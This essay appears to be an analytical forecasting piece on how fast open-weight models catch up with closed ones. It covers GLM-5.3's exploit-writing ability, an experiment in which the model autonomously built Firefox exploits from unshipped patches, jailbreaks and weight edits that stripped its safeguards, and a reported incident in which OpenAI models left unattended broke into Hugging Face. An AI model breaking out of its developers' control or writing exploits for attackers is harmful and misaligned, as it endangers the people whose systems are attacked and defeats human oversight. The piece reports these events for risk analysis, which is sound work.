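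Lambert took the other side from the start, with some reservations. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that an open Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares because the danger to computer systems was present rather than hypothetical. By 26 June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already made it irrelevant whether Mythos was withheld. That was premature for exploit writing. GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking at the time, later failed every task in an Anthropic test on which Mythos Preview had some success.

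### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The first three rows below are Z.ai's own results, as reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters and by eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These rows compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the modestly stronger successor that Anthropic released in June. The last two rows come from Anthropic, as reported in Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

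| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench (score) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitGym (tasks completed in a six-hour test) | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench (complete exploits only) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic's internal exploit test | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |

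The CyberGym result made headlines but is the least informative, because Epoch AI had judged in June that the test was practically saturated. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so a model can score far above its rate of complete exploits. On complete exploits, the two models were six successes apart in 410 attempts, which is well within chance. The internal test had only 100 tasks, so the gap between 4% and 6% is two tasks. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved none.

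Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to list its shares, as Tom's Hardware points out, so it had reasons to make an open rival look dangerous, but less reason to report that the rival nearly matched its own restricted model. CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

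Epoch AI estimated a longer lag on 16 October. On its Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. If both estimates count from the release of the weights, CAISI's puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of late April, just after Mythos Preview appeared, while Epoch AI's puts it level with those of some point between late January and late February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Lambert's claim that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures" is too strong. GLM-5.3 can write complete exploits without help, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, but it had not caught up on the broadest index.

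GLM-5.3 is also weak at long attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

GLM-5.3's availability to attackers partly makes up for its lesser skill. It refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of those methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They also altered a copy of GLM-5.3's weights so that the model refused only 6% of harmful requests.

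Running such a copy of the full model at a useful speed on one's own machines takes an enormous amount of computing power, as Tom's Hardware objects, but an attacker can rent machines or use the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. *a year to fix security*, a blog post by the programmer jyn, estimates that Flash needs $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. In one of Anthropic's tests, Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack on Chrome for $20.40, with eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

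### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before the new version reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers the *patch gap*. During this gap, an attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack anyone who hasn't yet received the fix. Mozilla makes the flaw harder to identify by describing security fixes as ordinary improvements.

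KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes the experiment, in which Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public at the time. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then let it work without help. The goal was to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

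GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing. It failed against Chrome, even after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

The same article reports that all six successful attacks also needed the same unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 rediscovered each time, so the successes were less independent than they look. Finding the flaw repeatedly is still impressive, and it goes beyond copying from published fixes. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI had reported it, so GLM-5.3 might not succeed against that version or later ones. Repeating the experiment on them would be the obvious next test.

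Closed models could do similar work months earlier. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. GLM-5.3's six out of six is not a better result, because it could choose the most promising fixes in each version, while Anthropic counted each patch separately. Anthropic also said this work had been slow in the past because few people have the expertise to do it, so a price of $1,000 matters mainly to attackers who could not have hired an expert.

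### After the weights came out

In October 2026, critical vulnerability disclosures rose so sharply that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert lists a flaw called PHP2Shell, a long-standing bug in the code-hosting software GitLab, and a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain.

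Little of this can be traced to open models. A disclosure usually means that somebody reported a flaw so it could be fixed, and the surge in serious vulnerabilities began in April, months before GLM-5.3 launched. Lambert expects that closed models found most of October's flaws, though he calls his error bars very high. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 with a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, so the model's visible contribution to the counts is partly defensive. Lambert also notes that cryptocurrency firms have always been hacked a lot, so the Binance case is weak evidence about AI.

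Attackers are interested in open models. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions show intent, but they don't show that anyone has been attacked with the model's help.

The best-known break-in by AI in 2026 involved closed models. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* reports that OpenAI left its own models unattended for days and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* reports similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and AISI. In these cases, developers or testers failed to control models during their own work, so the incidents are poor evidence about what criminals do with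 models.

On 14 November Lambert wrote that nobody had seen a major hack driven by a popular Chinese open model, but that one was "a matter of when, not if". Brand and Lambert still spoke of such an attack as a future event in their podcast of 2 December, a little over three months after the weights came out.

### Lambert's argument for an acceleration

Lambert first made his case a few weeks before Black October. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He concluded that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more break-ins, but that this would have looked like existing trends speeding up rather than a step change in risk.

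His October essay adds that an exploit is only one part of an attack, since whoever built the Firefox page would still have to get people to visit it and then profit from what it stole. Criminal groups resemble businesses with settled methods, so a gang that makes its money from deceptive emails won't start writing exploits just because a model can. Lambert also suspects that most companies have more resources than their attackers and will adopt open models faster.

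Earlier attacks give him some support. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo in under 10 hours. Both attacks came before GLM-5.3, so for some flaws the fastest attackers had little to gain from it.

However, an acceleration in writing exploits can itself cause a step change in exposure. While users are waiting for a fix,

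usable window = patch gap − time needed to build the exploit

Suppose a fix takes 14 days to reach users. An attacker who needs 30 days to exploit the flaw has no window, and cutting that to 15 days still leaves none. Cutting it to 2 days opens a 12-day window on every such fix. Epoch AI's figure of 12 to 48 hours would open a window at least that long. Lambert's distinction is therefore clearer for harm than for capability, and the amount of harm depends on whether anyone uses the window.

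He writes that he is nervous about the argument and is no expert in security. He regrets not having defined "fine", which he now thinks understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting a turbulent period, and he gives more credit to those who had predicted a new era of instability. He thinks hostile states have probably used these models to steal information quietly, but he doesn't know whether anyone is willing to use them at full force against public institutions. That uncertainty is the weakest point in his case, because a single actor willing to do so could make a calm record irrelevant.

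### Late harm, hidden causes and a head start

Three months without a known disaster is less reassuring than it sounds. If major attacks using open models happen at a steady average rate, and investigators trace only some of them to the model, then

chance of seeing none = e^(−attacks per month × share traced × months)

| Major attacks using open models | Share traced to the model | Chance of seeing none in 2 months | Chance of seeing none in 3 months |
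|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | All | 14% | 5% |
| One a month | A quarter | 61% | 47% |
| One every six months | All | 72% | 61% |
| One every six months | A quarter | 92% | 88% |

The rates are invented, but they show that the lack of reported incidents is good evidence against frequent, obvious disasters and almost no evidence against attacks that are rare or hard to trace. The evidence against such attacks is weaker still if attackers need months to change their methods.

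How quickly criminals change their methods is disputed. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous capabilities, argues that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If so, Lambert's picture of criminals with fixed routines will soon be out of date. Papadatos was responding to Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, who says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls that claim overstated. He and Delangue could both be right about different victims, since a large technology company can repair its own software in days, while a hospital has to wait for its suppliers and then schedule the work. Lambert's observation that the trouble had so far fallen on the operators of large digital products fits either view.

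Tracing an exploit is difficult because it may carry no sign of which model wrote it. The developer of a closed model can search its records for the customer responsible, but no developer has such records when a criminal runs an open model on a private machine. Known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if open models do as much damage.

The most direct objection to Lambert's claim about April is that defenders had nearly five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Project Glasswing's participants used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A calm autumn after that work can't show that an open Mythos would have been harmless in the spring, because it could equally be evidence that withholding the model worked. But finding flaws doesn't protect users until the fixes reach their machines, which jyn considers the hard part that remains.

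thezvi makes a related point in December, that AI will gain abilities nobody had thought to list, some of them with potentially terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. On that view, one orderly handover from closed to open models is little comfort about the next.

The evidence up to early December supports Lambert's claim that GLM-5.3 brought no visible disaster. His stronger claim, that Mythos could safely have been released openly in April, remains untested.

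### Observations that would settle it

Anyone who wants to test Lambert's view should choose the measures and the date before looking at the results. The end of August 2027, a year after the release of the weights, would allow time for slower attackers to adapt and for investigations to finish.

| Measure | Result expected from an acceleration | Result expected from a step change |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a published fix to the first attack | Keeps falling at about its earlier pace | Drops sharply for many products after August 2026 |
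| Damage from successful break-ins | Stays near a trend fitted before the release | Rises far above that trend |
| Groups carrying out complex attacks | Mostly the skilled groups that did so before | Many groups that had relied on simple fraud |
| Records from seized machines and hosting companies | Open models did minor jobs | Open models wrote the exploits |

The table omits the number of vulnerabilities because that number rises when defenders search harder. Only the fourth measure traces harm directly to open models. Police would need to look for model files and saved sessions on the machines they seize, and companies that rent out open models would need to keep enough records to answer a lawful request.

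The first three could also change because of better closed models, so the date of a rise is not enough to show its cause, but comparing products would help. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox for $1,000 but couldn't attack Chrome for $100,000. If criminals are using open models, attacks inside the patch gap should increase first on software those models can exploit, and only later on software they can't. Testers would have to repeat Epoch AI's experiment on a range of products with every new leading open model, since the comparison stops working once an open model can exploit them all.

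## Forecasting when open models cross the next threshold

The warnings of April 2026 described what might happen once an open model matched Mythos, but a hospital or software company also needs to know roughly when to expect that. Past lags between closed and open models can give a range of dates. But the forecaster has to decide beforehand what will count as a crossing, because GLM-5.3 matched Mythos on some tests and not on others.

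### Turning past lags into dates

A forecast takes four steps:

1. Write down what will count as a crossing: the test, its version, the score and who will measure it. Require that outsiders can download the weights.
2. Find the date on which a closed model first met that standard.
3. Collect past waits for the same kind of task, and add a short, a middling and a long one to that date.
4. Adjust the results for anything that has changed since, and record the reason for each adjustment.

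The wait for a given capability level is the time from when a closed model first reached it to when an open model did. This wait is usually longer than the lag analysts quote when an open model is released, because they measure that lag only from the highest level the model reaches and leave out the older, lower levels it passes on the same day. A forecaster who uses lags at release will therefore expect open models to cross the next threshold too soon. Leaving out waits that haven't ended yet also makes forecasts too early.

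Epoch AI estimates that open models have recently been about four months behind closed ones on general ability but six to seven months behind in hacking, so a forecast should use lags from the same kind of task. The developer's country can matter too. In their December podcast, Brand and Lambert put Chinese open models four to six months behind and American ones usually eight to nine. A government agency barred from using Chinese models should count only how long American open models have taken to catch up.

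### The forecast for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Suppose that on that day a forecaster defined a crossing as an open model outscoring it on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Epoch AI's first estimate of the average lag had been about three months. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had just found an average of nearly five months across 18 benchmarks. The private tests in *How far behind are open models?* gave 8 to 10 months. Waits of 3, 5 and 8 months cover most of that range:

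| Assumed wait | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 September 2026 |
| 5 months | 9 November 2026 |
| 8 months | 9 February 2027 |

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release and five days before the middle date. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every closed model before Fable 5.1, including Fable 5.

One correct forecast proves little, since any release in the five months between the first and last dates would have fallen within the range. A forecast is easier to test if it includes probabilities. The forecaster could give a 25% chance to each of four periods: before 9 September, 9 September to 9 November, 9 November to 9 February, and after 9 February. Over many such forecasts, about half of the crossings should come before the middle date. If 9 September passes without a crossing, each remaining period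 has a one-in-three chance, so the chance of a crossing by 9 November falls from 50% to 33%.

The forecast should start from Fable 5's release date, even though ChinaTalk described how a US export-control order made the model unavailable soon afterward. Past waits are also measured from closed models' release dates. Starting from the day Anthropic restored access would push the forecast date back without any reason to think that open developers had slowed down.

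### Crossing on an index and crossing in use

Kimi K3, an open model, passed Fable 5 much earlier on another index, the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built from four agentic tests. Moonshot AI released K3's weights on 27 July, so the wait was 48 days, well short of the assumed three months. The choice of index alone moves the crossing date by more than three months.

The version of the index also matters. On 25 October, Lambert placed Kimi K3.1 Pro about fourth on the Intelligence Index. Three days later, Lambert wrote about version 5 of the index, on which eight closed models scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A forecast that an open model would reach the top five could have been right or wrong, depending on the version.

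Neither index shows whether an open model can replace Fable 5 at work, and Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 there. A forecast about use needs its own standard, for instance that programmers using the same harness correct the open model no more often than Fable 5 over a month. By that standard, no open model had been shown to match Fable 5 by 5 December, almost six months after Fable 5 came out. Forecasters should publish separate ranges for the index and for use, with longer waits for use.

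### Two forecasts from the spring of 2026

Dborin used a straight line through the lags on the Intelligence Index to forecast that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index. The forecast also failed on the Intelligence Index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47.

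Dborin did not really believe the straight line. The post jokes about cashing in one's pension and moving to a remote island, then turns to the 18 benchmarks and their flat average. That average, if used as a forecast, implies a lag of about 150 days on 3 December, which is roughly eight weeks too long, whereas the straight line was 13 weeks too short. The comparison is loose because Raschka's figure comes from a single index. Still, the line was never a plausible model of the lag, since extending it for another year would have put open models months ahead of closed ones without explaining how.

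In late May, Lambert wrote in Interconnects (2026) that he didn't expect an open-weight Mythos in 2026. He had spoken to most of the Chinese developers and thought they lacked the resources to scale up training soon. The richer companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, seemed to him more cautious about safety. By 30 October he had concluded that GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August, had crossed the Mythos threshold.

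By Lambert's own later judgement, the forecast failed after about three months. Epoch AI's hacking index supports the forecast, since it puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. Lambert had named no test in May, and he had described Mythos as an achievement in software engineering as well as security, but the forecast was wrong for writing complete exploits.

Past lags would have given a better forecast. Adding lags of 3, 5 and 8 months to the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April gives 7 July, 7 September and 7 December, all in 2026. Counting from the public release of Fable 5 in June moves only the last date into 2027. Lambert was right that Chinese developers lacked computing power, but Z.ai needed to match Mythos at only one kind of work, which takes much less computing power than matching the whole model.

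### Computing power and algorithms

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is a careful attempt to explain how AI companies with less computing power keep up with the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower can invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods or train on its rivals' outputs, but each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

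A simple model shows how such advantages translate into months. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If the leaders' and followers' effective compute grow at the same rate, then

lag in months = 12 × ln(G/s) / ln(g)

G is the leaders' computing power divided by the followers', s is the factor by which copying reduces the computing power the followers need, and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The tenfold gap below is close to Epoch AI's comparison, and the other numbers are invented.

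| Computing gap (G) | Saving from copying (s) | Yearly growth (g) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None (1) | 10 | 12 months |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 4.8 months |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 months |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 8.4 months |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 3.7 months |

Halving the saving from copying lengthens the lag as much as doubling the computing gap. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag if it reaches everyone, because the whole field then passes any given level sooner. An improvement that a leader keeps secret lengthens the lag, just as extra computing power for that leader would.

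Epoch AI doubts that followers will invent better methods faster than the leaders. A shortage of computing power pushes followers to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several. But AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so followers can test fewer ideas. Some methods also save more computing power in larger training runs, which favors the leaders.

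Copying an advance is easier than making it first. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek may have trained R1 with a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned a method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so followers evidently don't wait for each new closed model to start training.

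### Distillation and the defences against it

Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably helps followers more than anything else does, cutting the computing power they need several-fold for a broad range of skills. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic accuses Z.ai of extracting hacking skills from American models to build GLM-5.3. If true, this would help explain why Lambert's argument about resources failed.

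How much a model learns this way depends on its size and on the subject. Of the smaller Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the best scored 94.3% on the mathematics test MATH, close to R1's 97.3%. It was further behind on the science test GPQA, with 62.1% to R1's 71.5%, and the smallest model scored only 33.8%.

Trailing developers have been collecting leading models' outputs on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it linked to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

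The White House alleged that Moonshot AI had used Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot AI attributes K3's performance to changes in its architecture. Moonshot AI announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so Fable's outputs could have shaped only the last part of K3's training. Outputs from older Claude models could have contributed earlier.

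Both leading American companies strengthened their defences that autumn. These defences mainly protect the model's written reasoning, which is more useful for training a student model than the final answer is.

- **Anthropic, 12 October.** The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic stops reasoning from moving between accounts, blocks suspicious requests automatically and charges for some of the requests it blocks.
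- **OpenAI, 20 November.** In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

These reductions may matter less than they appear to. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, still well above 4 billion, while a 99% cut would leave it with 1 billion, which is below. The comparison is only rough, because the two figures concern different models.

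An OpenAI experiment is another reason for caution, because it suggests that hiding a model's reasoning may slow a follower without stopping it. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's programming and security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw the summaries shown to ordinary users. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power tested, and it did worse than the other copy with less.

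Followers can also switch to distilling from another company's models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, cites a person familiar with Moonshot AI who said the defences had slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models. Another source said the defences had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its protections will last, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

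Defences against distillation should lengthen open models' lag for now, though probably by less than the headline percentages imply. Lambert (2026) argued in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that distillation was already becoming less relevant because models increasingly learn from their own trial and error.

### Practice tasks, talent and money

That trial and error takes place in reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly paid more than $10 million for single environments. Lambert explains that followers, often in China, buy similar ones later at a steep discount. Buying them shortens the followers' lag, though they have to wait for the discount. Exclusive contracts, or an American ban on selling environments to Chinese companies, would lengthen the lag.

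Cheap training environments raise an open model's score on a benchmark index more than they improve its performance in actual use, because they can imitate the index's tests. They also help more in programming than in law, accounting or medicine, where much less of the necessary data is public. Forecasters should therefore expect open models to take longer to cross a threshold in office work than in programming.

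Skilled people can make up for some of the missing computing power. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, who thinks Moonshot AI's staff are probably as good as those at the American companies. Patel also thinks most of the best American researchers work for closed developers, so spending a few billion dollars on an open model wouldn't be enough to overtake Chinese developers. This may help explain why American open models have been further behind. Epoch AI expects talent to favour the leaders overall, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after allowing for living costs.

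Funding also favours closed developers. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, which can pay for more computing power, better environments and higher salaries. Open developers depend more on investors and on companies with other products to sell, such as Nvidia. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Lambert feared that the company's funding would stop. Huang soon returned, and Amazon released Ergo shortly afterwards, so the immediate risk has eased.

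Closed developers can also use their best agents to speed up their own research before anyone else has those agents. In April, Epoch AI judged the benefit possibly noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. OpenAI's agents have since become much better at research tasks. Followers have weaker agents and fewer chips to run them on, so the lag could widen even if the computing gap stayed the same.

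Finally, open models can cross the threshold only if a developer publishes the weights. On 16 October, China proposed adding AI models to its list of controlled exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exporters of the listed technologies must already register, though it isn't settled what counts as exporting a model. The draft didn't stop Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the proposal. But a final rule that covered weights could indefinitely delay an open model crossing the threshold, however good Chinese models became.

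### The American chip rule as a test

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence when a foreign data centre gives a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres and can cover chips already installed. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

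ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would set back China's supply for advanced training by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping 60% would set it back a little over six months. The delay in capability should be shorter than the delay in computing power, because followers can still copy.

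The rule may stop much less than that. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for an app's users. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it firmly.

Moonshot AI is especially exposed because it rents chips for training and prefers overseas providers. According to The Business Times' source, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual 6 months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. The source thought Kimi K4 might slip to around the middle of 2027. If each release arrived 3 months behind, going from 6 months between releases to 12 would raise the average lag from 6 months to 9, because the lag grows between releases. Tom's Hardware also mentions an estimate of 9 months for Chinese models if distillation becomes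 harder still. But other developers and smaller updates, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, can fill the time between major releases, so the lag of the best open model should grow by less.

A forecast of when open models will match Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, has to allow for these changes. An open model crosses this threshold when it scores at least as high as Fable 5.2 on the same edition of the Progress Index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points short.

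| Case | Unadjusted wait | Adjusted wait | Forecast date | Reason for the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 months | 3 months | 9 February 2027 | A model already in training could still arrive on time |
| Middle | 5 months | 7 months | 9 June 2027 | GLM-5.5 is late, and distillation has become harder |
| Late | 8 months | 12 months | 9 November 2027 | Moonshot AI could lose its rented chips |

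The adjustments are judgements. Forecasters can test them against the next releases but not against past data, because the rule and the stronger defences are new. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that distillation defences should mostly slow the smaller updates between major releases, while limits on rented chips should slow the major releases themselves, which need huge training runs.

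Developers also differ in their exposure to the chip rule. DeepSeek has been training its next major model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Comparing DeepSeek with Moonshot AI should help separate the rule's effect from other changes in the same months. At its previous pace, Moonshot AI would release Kimi K4 in January 2027.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
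|---|---|
| Kimi K4 comes out late, but DeepSeek V5 is strong and on time | Losing rented chips slowed Moonshot AI |
| Both come out late or weak | The distillation defences hurt both, or Huawei's chips also fell short |
| Kimi K4 is on time although Moonshot AI lost its overseas access | Chinese chips or better methods made up the loss |
| Kimi K4 is on time and Moonshot AI kept its overseas access | The rule had little effect on Moonshot AI's chip supply, so the forecast of delay remains untested |

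## Working out what a crossing changes

Suppose a hospital expects an open model to match Claude Fable 5.2 in June 2027. It still has to work out what will be different in July, because the closed model will already have been on sale for seven months. Four questions help:

- Who can use the capability who couldn't before?
- What does it cost them?
- What control do the developer and the authorities lose?
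- Can anyone reverse the change if it turns out badly?

Here are rough answers for two of the crossings in 2026:

| Question | Everyday coding: Kimi K3 reaches the level of Claude Opus 4.5 | Writing exploits: GLM-5.3 comes close to Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains access? | Mainly companies that can't send their code to a closed developer or that want to adapt the model | Anyone Anthropic had kept out, including criminals |
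| At what cost? | About $7 for a session on a hosted copy | About $1,000 for an attack on Firefox |
| What control disappears? | Moonshot AI can't alter or withdraw the copies, which suits its customers | Nobody can monitor or ban a user who runs a private copy |
| Can anyone reverse it? | A company can switch models, perhaps over several months | No, so defenders have to fix the software instead |

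The answers differ mostly because of who already had access to the closed model. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.5, so for most programmers an open equivalent mainly lowered the price. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so GLM-5.3 made exploit writing available to a much larger group.

### Who can run the largest models

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, and Kimi K3's take up 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that running K3 on vLLM, a program for running open models, requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for commercial traffic. Mozilla's configuration lists 64 chips or more. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small needs only one B300 chip, but models of that size score far below the best.

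To see when running K3 yourself costs less than paying a host, we can assume that a chip rents for $5 an hour (an invented price) and that every coding session uses as many tokens as Dubach's trial of K3.

| Way of getting the work done | Price | Sessions a month at which renting beats hosted K3 | Sessions a month at which renting beats Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, by the token | $23.92 a session | – | – |
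| Claude Opus 4.8, by the token | $11.96 a session | – | – |
| Kimi K3, hosted by another company | $7.18 a session | – | – |
| Kimi K3 on 8 rented chips | $29,200 a month | 4,070 | 1,220 |
| Kimi K3 on 64 rented chips | $233,600 a month | 32,500 | 9,770 |

If a session lasts an hour and everyone works office hours, 4,070 sessions a month means about 23 people using the model at any time during the working day. Eight chips may not be enough to serve them. With 64 chips, the number is about 185. Renting makes sense for a large company or a hosting business, but a small firm would need a reason other than price, such as a legal duty to keep its data in-house.

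A subscription can make the closed model even cheaper. According to SemiAnalysis figures that thezvi quotes, Anthropic's $200-a-month Claude Ultra plan allows up to $2,460 of Claude Fable 5.2 usage at list prices, or $11,726 of Claude Opus 5.5 usage. Someone who used the full Fable allowance would pay 8% of the list price. At that rate, Dubach's session would cost about $2 with Fable, less than the $7.18 he paid for K3. But few subscribers use their full allowance, and companies that build a model into their products usually pay by the token.

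Token prices also mislead when one model needs more tokens than another. Congressional investigators found American models up to 30 times as expensive per token as Chinese ones, but *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) points out that the investigators did not work out the cost of running the Chinese models privately. AISI compared what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, a ratio of 2.5. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro $0.28, a ratio of 45. Buyers should compare costs on a sample of their own tasks, because no general ratio will be close enough.

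### Why open developers want a share of the revenue

Under a permissive licence such as MIT, the developer pays for the training and any hosting company can sell access to the model. Lambert wrote in October that hosts were making solid margins on open models because chips were so scarce.

Developers have begun to ask for part of that money. Amazon released Ergo under a revenue-sharing licence that also includes an acceptable-use policy. New licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China.

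Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, calls the trend "two steps backwards" from the open licences that developers adopted after DeepSeek-R1. He doubts that Ergo's fees will matter to a company as rich as Amazon, given the legal work they create for it and its customers. Lambert asks whether the fees bring in much. Nvidia and Thinking Machines still use very open licences, and Nvidia can afford to because it sells chips to whoever hosts the model.

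Licences only constrain people who worry about being sued. A revenue-sharing requirement in the licence makes an open model more expensive for honest companies but not for criminals, so it should have no effect on misuse. It may still keep open developers in business.

### Will open equivalents erode closed developers' margins?

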